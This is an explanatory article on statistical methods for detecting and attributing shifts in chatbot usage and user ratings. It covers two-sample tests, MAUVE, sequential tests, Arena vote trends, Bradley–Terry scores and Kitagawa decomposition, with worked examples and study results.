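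Some labels can be checked against records that don't depend on a language model, though a label for personal advice can't, because no such record exists. For Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with automatic logs of whether a session had added or deleted lines of code. The logs showed such changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. This measures how often the label is right when the classifier applies it. The correction formula instead uses the share of all coding sessions that the classifier finds, which Anthropic could estimate by starting from the logs.

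To correct for migration, a provider can add up each kind of use across all its products, including enterprise accounts and the API. The total needs a common unit. In the June edition, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. If use is counted in messages, a writer who switches from chat to Claude Code seems to have almost stopped writing. Counting finished pieces of work would avoid this, but the provider would have to classify sessions the same way in every product. Even then, the total would miss anyone who had moved to a competitor.

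## Detecting a shift in what users ask

After ruling out changes in the measurement, an analyst can compare what users asked in two periods. Two samples of messages always differ a little, even if both come from the same afternoon. The analyst needs to know whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, and how large it is. Statisticians use a two-sample test to look for a distribution shift, which here means a difference in how often each kind of query occurs. The same tests work on ratings.

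### Turning queries into numbers

The simplest way to describe a month of chatbot use is to list the share of each category from a usage classifier. The list is easy to read, but it doesn't show changes within a category, such as users asking for less homework help and more workout plans.

Embeddings keep more detail. Each message in a month becomes a point, and a change of that kind would change where some of the points fall. But the embedding model determines which messages lie close together. If it puts a polite request and a rude one at the same point, no test on those embeddings can show that users have become ruder.

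### Comparing two samples

For category shares, a common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the lists of shares in the two periods and $M$ for their average. Then

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when categories common in $P$ are rare in $M$. JS is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the periods have no category in common. If requests for personal advice rise from 4% to 7% of messages and the other categories shrink in proportion, JS is only about 0.003. Chance alone would produce a JS of about 0.008 between two samples of 1,000 messages sorted into OpenAI's 24 kinds of request, so the analyst would need much larger samples to detect the rise. JS also doesn't show which category changed,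 or in which direction.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings directly, without categories. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two messages are. For $n$ messages $x_i$ from March and $m$ messages $y_j$ from September, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq i'} k(x_i, x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq j'} k(y_j, y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

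The first two terms are the average similarity within each month, and the last is twice the average similarity between months. If nothing has changed, a March message resembles a September message as much as it resembles another March message, and the result is close to zero.

To decide whether the MMD is larger than chance alone would explain, the analyst runs a permutation test. They pool the messages, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute MMD again. After 999 shuffles, they count how many gave a value at least as large as the real one. If ten did, the p-value is 11/1,000, or about 0.01. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the test then has exactly the false-alarm rate the analyst chose, provided the messages are interchangeable when nothing has changed.

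With a suitable kernel and enough data, MMD can detect any difference between two sets of embeddings. But the computation grows with the number of pairs, and two samples of a million messages contain about two trillion pairs. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) is one attempt to reduce this computation. An MMD of 0.04 is also hard to interpret in terms of what users typed.

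A classifier two-sample test, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), gives a result that is easier to interpret. The analyst labels each message with its month, shuffles the messages and splits them into a training set and a test set. They then train a classifier to predict the month and compare its accuracy on the test set with 50%. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on $n$ test messages has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 messages.

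If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + d$, and the analyst accepts a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the probability of detecting the shift is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - d^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example of personal advice, the best possible classifier would guess September for every advice request and March for everything else. It would be right 51.5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at $\alpha = 0.05$, the analyst would need about 6,900 test messages, plus those used for training.

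Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on conference papers from different subject areas. It told the areas apart in every trial for all five pairings, while the standard version of MMD succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pairing. The analyst can also read the messages that the classifier was most confident about, which often shows what changed. But the messages used for training can't also count towards the result, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic, which makes the test less sensitive. Accuracy near 50% may also mean only that the classifier was too weak to detect a difference. A classifier can also succeed by picking up a trivial difference, such as the word "September" in the messages.

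MAUVE is a measure that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It embeds both samples, clusters all the points together with k-means, and counts how much of each sample falls into each cluster. This gives two lists of shares, $P$ and $Q$. MAUVE then compares each list with every mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, and plots the points

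$$\left(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right) \quad \text{for } 0 < \lambda < 1$$

The score is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the lists are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different, so a low score means a large shift. At $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the average of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The constant $c$ and the number of clusters both affect the score. Pillutla and colleagues recommend $c = 5$ and use 500 clusters by default. They found that other choices changed the values but hardly changed which texts ranked as closest, so MAUVE is better for ranking several comparisons made in the same way than for judging one value alone. MAUVE also misses some changes. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the clusters respond to changes in syntax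 and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that MAUVE, with two of the three embedding models tried, failed to penalise text whose sentences had switched places.

### Which shifts are hard to detect

The best-known comparison of such tests used images. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton altered pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects in various ways and recorded how often each test detected the change at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

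The most successful method ran the images through an existing ten-class classifier and compared the two samples' probabilities for each class separately. Because ten tests have ten chances of a false alarm, each test had to pass a threshold ten times as strict (a Bonferroni correction). This method detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. When the researchers used only the most likely class for each image, the rates fell to 22% and 57%. Usage classifiers normally record only one label per message, so a provider that also stored the probabilities might detect shifts sooner.

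A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected 21% of the shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000. MMD detected 43% with 100 images, but Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 because it requires so much computation.

In image experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the kind of shift affected detection at least as much as the choice of test. Strong rotation, zooming and displacement were detected in 70% of trials with 100 images. When the researchers removed some of the images of one class, the best method detected the change in 7% of trials with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. A rise in requests for personal advice resembles this second case, because the individual messages look ordinary and only their proportions change. The researchers left text to future work, so their percentages are only a rough guide for chatbot data.

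### Why significance is not size

Chatbot providers have so much data that they can detect shifts too small to matter. Suppose that writing makes up 20.0% of a million messages in March and 20.2% of a million in September. Treating the messages as independent, the difference divided by its standard error is

$$z = \frac{0.202 - 0.200}{\sqrt{0.201 \times 0.799 \times (10^{-6} + 10^{-6})}} \approx 3.5$$

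Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,400 comparisons, so the gap is highly significant, although only one message in 500 has changed category. With 1,000 messages per month, a rise from 20% to 23% is 15 times as large but would give a $z$ of only 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96. A p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the size of the sample, so an analyst should report the change itself with an interval, which in the first example runs from 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points.

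Rabanser and colleagues found a real shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as random samples from one collection. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The p-value was below one in a billion, but the shift did not harm the classifier.

Measures such as MMD and MAUVE have no natural units, so the analyst needs a baseline. One option is to split one month's data in half at random many times and compute the measure between the two halves each time. This shows how far apart two samples can be when nothing has changed. Comparing consecutive months without a model release gives a stricter baseline, because it includes ordinary drift from holidays, news and new users.

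### Counting users instead of messages

The calculation of $z$ assumed that every message is an independent piece of evidence. In practice, a person who asked for help with a cover letter yesterday is likely to ask again today. If each user sends $b$ messages, and $\rho$ is the correlation between messages from the same user, the variance of a share grows by a factor of

$$1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

Suppose each month's million messages come from 50,000 users who send 20 each, and $\rho$ is 0.3. The factor is then 6.7, so a million messages carry as much information as about 149,000 independent ones. The $z$ of 3.5 drops to 1.4, and the difference is no longer significant. In real data the factor is usually larger, because a few users send far more messages than the rest.

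To allow for this, the analyst can resample users. They draw users at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original data, take all the messages of each user they draw, and recompute the shift. If a user was active in both months, the analyst includes the messages from both, because they come from the same person. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval for the shift.

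The other tests also need to keep each user's messages together. A permutation test should shuffle whole users. In a classifier test, all of a user's messages should go into either the training set or the test set. If a heavy user joined in June and sends the same template every day, a classifier that has been trained on the template will correctly label that user's test messages as September, but only because it has detected one person. Outsiders can't make any of these corrections with OpenAI Signals, which publishes monthly shares without showing which messages came from the same user.

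### Checking again every month

If an analyst repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each run. Twelve independent monthly tests would raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years in which nothing changed. An analyst who tests seven topics separately each month should expect about four false alarms in such a year. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but the analyst must know in advance how many tests they will run, and each test becomes less sensitive to real changes.

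Sequential tests allow the analyst to look as often as they like. One family of them works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each new observation, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. Write $W_t$ for the wealth after $t$ bets and $S_t$ for the factor by which bet $t$ multiplies it:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times S_t$$

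If nothing has changed, no strategy can be expected to make money, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5%, the analyst can check the wealth after every message and raise the alarm when it reaches 20.

For example, suppose that 4% of messages have always been requests for personal advice, and the analyst bets that the share is now 7%. Each advice request multiplies the wealth by 7/4, and each other message multiplies it by 93/96. If the share is still 4%, the average factor is exactly 1. If the share is 7%, the wealth will typically reach 20 after about 310 messages. This assumes that the analyst knows the old share precisely and takes each message from a different user.

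In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), Richter, He and colleagues used this approach to monitor chatbots' replies, training a small neural network on earlier data to place the bets. They removed the safety training from three chatbots to different degrees and tested whether the toxicity of the replies had changed. For one of the three, Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 replies. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three.

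Richter and colleagues also added a tolerance, which reduces the winnings from each bet so that the wealth grows only if the shift exceeds a size chosen in advance. This would be useful for queries too, since a provider doesn't want an alarm for every change of 0.2 points. The test would need some adapting, because Richter's team could give both versions of a model the same prompts, but last year's users and this year's users write different ones.

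### A year of WildChat prompts

The largest study of shifts in real prompts is *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), by Seegmiller and Preum. They took the opening prompts of 479,000 English conversations in WildChat, from April 2023 to May 2024, and divided them by time, user and place. They split the period into 12 equal parts, which they call months. They sorted users into eight groups according to how early someone first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. They also picked nine cities, states and regions to compare, including Paris, Tokyo and California.

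They used these to build 192 settings, each of which pairs training prompts with evaluation prompts from a later month, another group or another place. They measured the shift in each setting with MAUVE, using 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 evaluation prompts. To test whether the shift affected the quality of a model's answers, they fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They then compared a model trained on the wrong period, group or place with one trained on matching data. Both answered 100 evaluation prompts per setting, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

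| Comparison | Settings | Mean MAUVE | Mismatched model loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later months | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different user groups | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different places | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples of prompts | 72 pairs | 0.96 | not measured | | |

All three kinds of comparison show far more shift than the random samples, and the shift over time grows with the gap between months. The other measures mostly show the same pattern, but user groups differ slightly less than random samples on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on one set of prompts predicts the other.

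The random baseline is probably too lenient, though. Seegmiller and Preum sampled prompts at random, not users, so a heavy user's prompts could land in both samples and make them look alike. Splits by user group or place put each heavy user on one side only. Some of the paper's examples suggest this matters. Both prompts it shows from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports, and both from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed" story. A few heavy users could account for much of the difference between two states. Splitting users at random, instead of prompts, would show how much of the difference comes from heavy users.

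Language may explain part of the rest. One of the example prompts from Paris is in French, so the English filter let some non-English text through. WildChat also has no accounts, and the study counts each IP address as a user. It therefore counts an office that shares one address as a single busy user, and someone whose address changes as a late adopter.

The average loss rate of 73% that Seegmiller and Preum report combines very different results. Without a shift, the two models would win about equally often. In the comparisons across time, the mismatched model lost 44% and won 37%, a modest disadvantage. The training sets for different months also overlap, because a model matched to month 7 trains on everything up to month 7, and the mismatched model might train on everything up to month 3. In the other comparisons, the matched model trained only on the group or place in question.

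That difference in design may be why user groups, which are more alike than months according to MAUVE, show about twice the loss rate. It also means that a MAUVE score can't be converted into an expected loss. The study has no control in which both models train on random samples, so it is hard to tell whether something else in the set-up favoured the matched models. GPT-4o's preferences may also differ from those of the users who wrote the prompts. The models were small and only lightly fine-tuned, so the results may not carry over to a frontier chatbot trained on far more varied data. The paper's total of 4.68 million training prompts counts each training set once for every setting in which it appears.

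### Putting a shift into words

A product team can't tell from a MAUVE score of 0.54 what users now ask for. Early tools described such changes with lists of words and grammatical patterns. *DetAIL* (2022), a system by Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues at IBM and several universities, hides one word of a message at a time and checks how much less unusual the message looks without it. After training on insurance reviews, it flagged a news sentence about sleeping badly, mainly because of words such as "parents" and "sleep". That helps with a single message, but someone still has to work out what thousands of flagged words have in common.

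Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts. Later prompts seemed longer and more elaborate, with more instructions about format. They were right to present this only as a hypothesis, because they had picked pairs in which the later prompt was especially unlike the earlier data. One of their examples is a template for writing Midjourney prompts, a very common request in WildChat. If many users copied the same template, the average prompt would become longer even if everyone else wrote as before.

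A language model can do this reading on a larger scale, as long as the analyst tests its suggestions on data it hasn't seen. The analyst divides the users into two halves. A model reads the first half's messages from both months and proposes differences as statements that are true or false of a single message, such as "the user specifies a format for the answer". A second model checks each statement against the other half's messages, without knowing which month they come from. If a statement is true of 12% of March messages and 19% of September messages, and resampling users gives an interval for the difference that excludes zero, the analyst has described part of the shift and measured its size.

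The held-out half is necessary because language models readily find patterns in any two sets of text. If the model proposes 40 differences and none is real, about two will still pass a test at the 5% level, so the analyst has to correct for the number of proposals. The second model also makes errors, which the analyst should estimate by hand, as for any usage classifier. The list covers only differences that the first model proposed. To check how much it misses, the analyst can train one classifier to predict the month from the confirmed statements alone and another to predict it from the full text. If the second is much more accurate, the list is missing something important.

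Suppose this analysis shows that requests for personal advice rose from 4% to 7%, give or take half a point, and that most of the new ones begin with a practical question. A warmer model, a wave of new users or a hard winter could each have produced the same September sample, and therefore the same statistics. To tell these causes apart, the analyst needs information that the messages don't contain, starting with who sent them and when those people first signed up.

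## Detecting a shift in ratings and finding its source

A two-sample test can show that ratings have changed, but not why. Suppose approval, the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, rises after a company releases a new model. The new model may give better answers. But different people may be rating, or the same people may be rating different conversations. Users may be asking easier questions. They may also have become more lenient, and now give a thumbs-up to answers they used to give a thumbs-down.

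### Who chooses to rate

An approval rate is an average over the users who chose to rate. Write $Y_i = 1$ if the user in conversation $i$ was satisfied with the reply and 0 otherwise, and $R_i = 1$ if they rated it. The company observes

$$a = \frac{\sum_i R_i Y_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

which leaves out everyone with $R_i = 0$. If $q$ is the share of all users who were satisfied, and $r_s$ and $r_d$ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who rate, then

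$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r_s}{r_d}$$

Approval therefore rises if more users are satisfied, but also if dissatisfied users rate less often.

Suppose users are satisfied in 7,000 of 10,000 conversations in March. If 2% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users rate, the company gets 140 thumbs-ups and 120 thumbs-downs, for an approval rate of 54%. By September, many dissatisfied users have decided that the button changes nothing, and the share of dissatisfied users who press it has fallen to 1%. Thumbs-downs fall to 30 and approval rises to 82%, although just as many users are dissatisfied as before.

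Separate counts of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs can help identify the cause. If the new model had satisfied 2,250 more users, thumbs-downs would also have fallen to 30, but thumbs-ups would have risen from 140 to 185. The counts aren't conclusive, because satisfied users may also have changed how often they rate.

Few users rate at all. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of signals such as mouse movements, cites an estimate of 1–3%. In the sample of ChatGPT ratings that Chatterji and colleagues examined, 86% were thumbs-up. That would mean about 92% of users were satisfied if dissatisfied users were twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and about 75% if they were half as likely. The sample also included only ratings followed by another message from the user, so it missed anyone who pressed thumbs-down and left.

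### Feedback in follow-up messages

Users who never rate a response still send follow-up messages. OpenAI's satisfaction classifier uses the user's next message to label the interaction good, bad or unknown. According to Chatterji and colleagues, good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

A change in topics could explain a little of this rise. The ratio of good to bad interactions was above 7 for self-expression but 2.7 for technical help. Technical help's share of messages fell by seven percentage points in a year. Even if self-expression had gained all seven, the share of good interactions would have risen by only about one percentage point, assuming clear labels are equally common in both topics. Better models, new users and changes in how people write to a chatbot could all have contributed to the rest.

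The comparison with direct ratings also shows a problem with ignoring the unknown label. About half of the ratings in the unknown group were thumbs-down, compared with 14% overall. Dissatisfied users seem more likely to move on without comment, so a ratio of good to bad labels leaves many of them out.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found much less satisfaction than OpenAI did. They labelled follow-up messages by hand, including those in 34 WildChat conversations, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare. They counted any request that implied a shortcoming as feedback, such as asking the chatbot to label the y-axis of a chart. The two results are not comparable because OpenAI has not published its classifier's prompt, so outsiders can't tell how it treats such requests.

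People can recognise this kind of feedback fairly consistently. Two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.74 when sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback. OpenAI's annotators agreed far less about satisfaction, perhaps partly because they did not see the chatbot's reply. Automatic detection with GPT-4o mini was much worse. It found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. With so many errors, a change in how users phrase complaints could easily look like a change in satisfaction.

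Even correctly labelled feedback doesn't always reflect the quality of the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests, so a model that refuses less could receive more praise. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort complaints from real conversations. The model classified 48% as complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and the rest as reflecting the user's own preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Complaints can therefore increase because users with more particular tastes have joined.

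### Rating old and new answers in both periods

A company can separate these causes with an experiment on saved answers. In March, while the new model is still in testing, the company has the old and new models answer a fixed set of queries and saves the answers. It pays a random sample of users to rate them and randomly assigns each person answers from one of the two models. In September, it has the same people and a fresh sample of users rate answers from the saved set, again assigned at random. Returning raters get queries they did not see in March, so they can't repeat a rating from memory.

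Because the queries are frozen, they can't become harder. Because everyone rates whatever they receive, dissatisfied users can't drop out of the average by staying silent. Suppose the approval rates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Raters | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| First group, in March | 70% | 76% |
| First group, in September | 64% | 70% |
| Fresh group, in September | 60% | 66% |

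Comparing the two columns isolates answer quality. The approval rate is six points higher for the new answers in every row. Comparing the first two rows isolates the rating standard, because the same people are rating the same kind of answer. Their approval rate is six points lower in September. Comparing the last two rows isolates the rater mix, because both groups are rating in the same month. The fresh group's approval rate is four points lower than the first group's.

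If each group gives half of the September ratings, average approval falls from 70% for old answers in March to 68% for new answers in September. The new model looks slightly worse, even though its better answers added six points, because stricter standards took away six and the new raters took away two.

The new model's advantage may not be six points in every row. If it grew to ten points in September, users would have come to value something the new model does better, such as writing in a warm tone. The effect of answer quality would then depend on who is rating and when. Detecting a six-point difference with 80% probability takes roughly 900 ratings per cell if each comes from a different person.

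The fresh group may differ from the first in practice at rating as well as in taste, so a difference between their ratings could come from either. If some of the first group drop out before September, the company should compare only the people who took part both times. It should also leave out queries whose correct answer changes, since a stored answer about this week's train strikes will be wrong by September. Raters judge answers to other people's questions, so they may not notice that advice about a marriage would be useless to the person who asked for it.

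If approval in the live product moved by more than the experiment explains, the company can next check the queries by having both models answer a set from September and mixing those answers in with the others. If the same raters approve of 64% of the old model's answers to March queries but 59% of its answers to September queries, the newer queries are harder for that model. Any remaining difference probably comes from who chose to rate or which conversations they rated.

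A language model could replace the human raters, and its standard would stay the same as long as the company kept the same version. But it might miss real improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers to difficult technical questions and had models revise the answers, with and without feedback on how to fix the error. In cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer 81% of the time when a small model wrote the revisions, but only 55% of the time when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash did.

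### Evidence that raters become stricter

The best evidence on users' changing standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes both early and late in the period, going from 15.5% to 23.3% across those pairs.

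A change in the mix of voters can't fully explain this. Among voters active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter. (The site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.) Newcomers were also stricter the later they arrived, with the share on their first recorded vote rising by 1.25 points for each month.

A shift toward harder prompts is more difficult to rule out, because prompts could change even though the models were frozen. Controlling for language, difficulty tags and other features of the prompt and conversation lowered the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts without follow-ups, it was 1.30. But voters may have asked for more in ways that the tags don't capture, and this can't be checked because the vote log contains no text.

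Chen and colleagues also tested a way to correct for the drift. For each of 18 frozen models, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted them from the model's results. The average trend dropped from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could use the same correction to avoid concluding that an unchanged model has got worse. Stricter voters and harder prompts would both affect all models at once, so the correction works in either case and its success doesn't show which happened. The researchers point out that stored answers to stored prompts would be a stricter test.

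### Scores from pairwise preferences

When a user picks the better of two answers, the same person judges both, so their strictness largely cancels out. In 2024, "both are bad" votes on Arena's frozen pairs rose by about 14 points, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed the same to within two points. Pairwise votes are therefore less sensitive to a changing standard, but they can't show whether both answers have improved.

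Arena turns these votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry model. If models $i$ and $j$ have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities the same, so a score of 1,200 in March can't be compared with a score of 1,250 in September unless something links the two months.

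A reference model that stays in the pool provides this link. Suppose the old model beats the reference in 60% of votes in March, and the new model beats it in 70% in September. The score differences from the reference are the log-odds of these percentages, 0.41 and 0.85, so the new model is 0.44 ahead of the old one and should beat it 61% of the time. If the company had retired the reference model in June, it could not have made this calculation.

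A direct comparison of old and new is still safer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes between versions of the same model were more lopsided than the versions' scores implied, with log-odds 1.37 times as large. With that multiplier, the new model in the example would win 65% of the time instead of 61%. The multiplier is uncertain. It fell to about 1.2 when the researchers counted ties, and in a smaller, more recent set of votes they could not rule out zero effect.

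Linking ratings through a reference model also assumes that the prompts stay similar. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated four models competing on two kinds of task, with the second kind gradually becoming more common. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because that model's results reflected only the earlier mix of tasks. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters without announcing it, compared with 47 models it listed as retired. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a correction that gives more weight to models with fewer votes, but reweighting old votes can't show how a retired model would do on current prompts.

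According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of Arena prompts in English fell from roughly four-fifths in April 2023 to a little over half in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a leaderboard for Chinese, then dropped back to 6.2% by January 2025. The mix of languages can affect rankings, since *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found pairs of models whose order reversed from one prompt language to another. A model could therefore move up the leaderboard because more Russian speakers started voting.

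A few voters can also have a large influence. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes, chosen for maximum effect, could change which model came first. A change at the top of the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that users' preferences have shifted.

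## Separating who uses a chatbot from how they use it

Messages about work fell from 51.6% of consumer ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, took these figures from version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals. Existing users may have changed their habits, or newcomers may use ChatGPT less for work than existing users do. Costa-Gomes and colleagues did not separate these two explanations for Copilot. A provider that knows when each user signed up can separate them with a method that demographers devised for comparing populations.

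### Splitting a change in two

One country can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because its people die at higher rates at the same ages. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for calculating how much of the difference comes from each cause. The same method can be used to compare two periods of chatbot data, with sign-up cohorts in place of age groups.

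Write $w$ for a group's share of all messages and $r$ for the share of the group's own messages that concern work. The group contributes $w \times r$ to the overall work share. If 0 marks the first period and 1 the second, the change in that contribution is

$$w_1 r_1 - w_0 r_0 = (w_1 - w_0)\,\frac{r_0 + r_1}{2} + \frac{w_0 + w_1}{2}\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms $w_1 r_0$ and $w_0 r_1$ cancel. Adding up all groups $g$, and writing a bar for the average of the two periods, gives the Kitagawa decomposition of the change in the overall share $S$:

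$$S_1 - S_0 = \underbrace{\sum_g (w_{g1} - w_{g0})\,\bar{r}_g}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \bar{w}_g\,(r_{g1} - r_{g0})}_{\text{behaviour effect}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | Share of all messages | Work share of the group's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Early users | 80% → 40% | 50% → 30% |
| Later users | 20% → 60% | 40% → 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 48% → 27% |

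The overall work share falls by 21 points. Early users lose 40 points of weight at an average work share of 40%, which subtracts 16 points. Later users gain 40 points of weight at an average work share of 32.5%, which adds 13 points. The composition effect is the sum of these, −3 points. Early users' work share drops by 20 points at an average weight of 60%, which subtracts 12 points. Later users' work share drops by 15 points at an average weight of 40%, which subtracts 6 points. The behaviour effect is the sum of these two changes, −18 points.

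Although the early users' share of messages halved, composition explains only a seventh of the fall because the two groups use the chatbot for work to a similar extent. The composition effect is also small if the groups differ greatly but their shares hardly change. In an example from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, race may strongly predict who is poor, yet a change in the racial mix may explain little of the change in poverty between two years.

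### Choices that alter the split

Kitagawa's formula averages the two periods, but an analyst can also use one period as the base. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes a version that first changes the composition with rates held constant, then changes the rates at the new composition. In the example, this gives −4 points for composition and −17 for behaviour. Changing the rates first gives −2 for composition and −19 for behaviour.

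A third option is to measure both effects from the first period, which gives −4 and −19. These add up to −23, so the analyst needs an interaction term of +2 to reach the actual change of −21. The interaction term is each group's change in weight times its change in rate, summed over all groups. Kitagawa's version gives half of it to each effect. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of these methods, her formula treats the two populations symmetrically.

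The interaction can be large enough to change the sign of the composition effect. If later users had stayed at 40% while everything else in the table happened as before, the overall work share would have fallen by 12 points, to 36%. At the starting rates, composition subtracts 4 points because later users had less work use than early users. At the final rates, it adds 4 points because later users had more. Kitagawa's version gives a composition effect of zero. An analyst who gets such different answers should report all of them.

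This choice matters less with monthly data, because the analyst can decompose each month's change and add up the results. Weights and rates move little within a month, so the interaction is small. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, prove a formula for continuous change. If weights and rates both change linearly, adding up ever smaller steps gives exactly Kitagawa's averages.

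The way an analyst divides users into groups often matters more, because a change in the mix of users inside a group counts as behaviour. Suppose the later users consist of office workers, whose messages are 60% work-related, and students, whose messages are 10% work-related. If office workers' share of the group's messages falls from 60% to 30%, the group's work share drops from 40% to 25%, as in the table, although nobody has changed their habits. Treating office workers and students as separate groups moves 6 points from behaviour to composition, which makes the split −9 and −12.

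Groups should also be defined by something that a user's habits can't change, such as the date they signed up. Subscription plans are unsuitable because a free user who finds ChatGPT useful at work may buy a subscription for that reason. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on ChatGPT's Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a cheap paid plan. If that user switched plans, a decomposition by plan would count part of their change in behaviour as a change in composition.

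The changing age of ChatGPT's users does not seem to explain the fall in work use. The share of messages from users aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Chatterji and colleagues found that about 23% of messages from users under 26 concerned work, and that this share rose with age, except among those over 65. An older user base should therefore have raised the work share. If older users' work share was 20 points higher (an assumed figure), the shift in age would have added a little under 2 points, but the actual share fell by 19. Work use also fell in every age group. Newcomers could still have caused the falls within age groups, since a 40-year-old who joined in 2026 may differ from one who joined in 2023.

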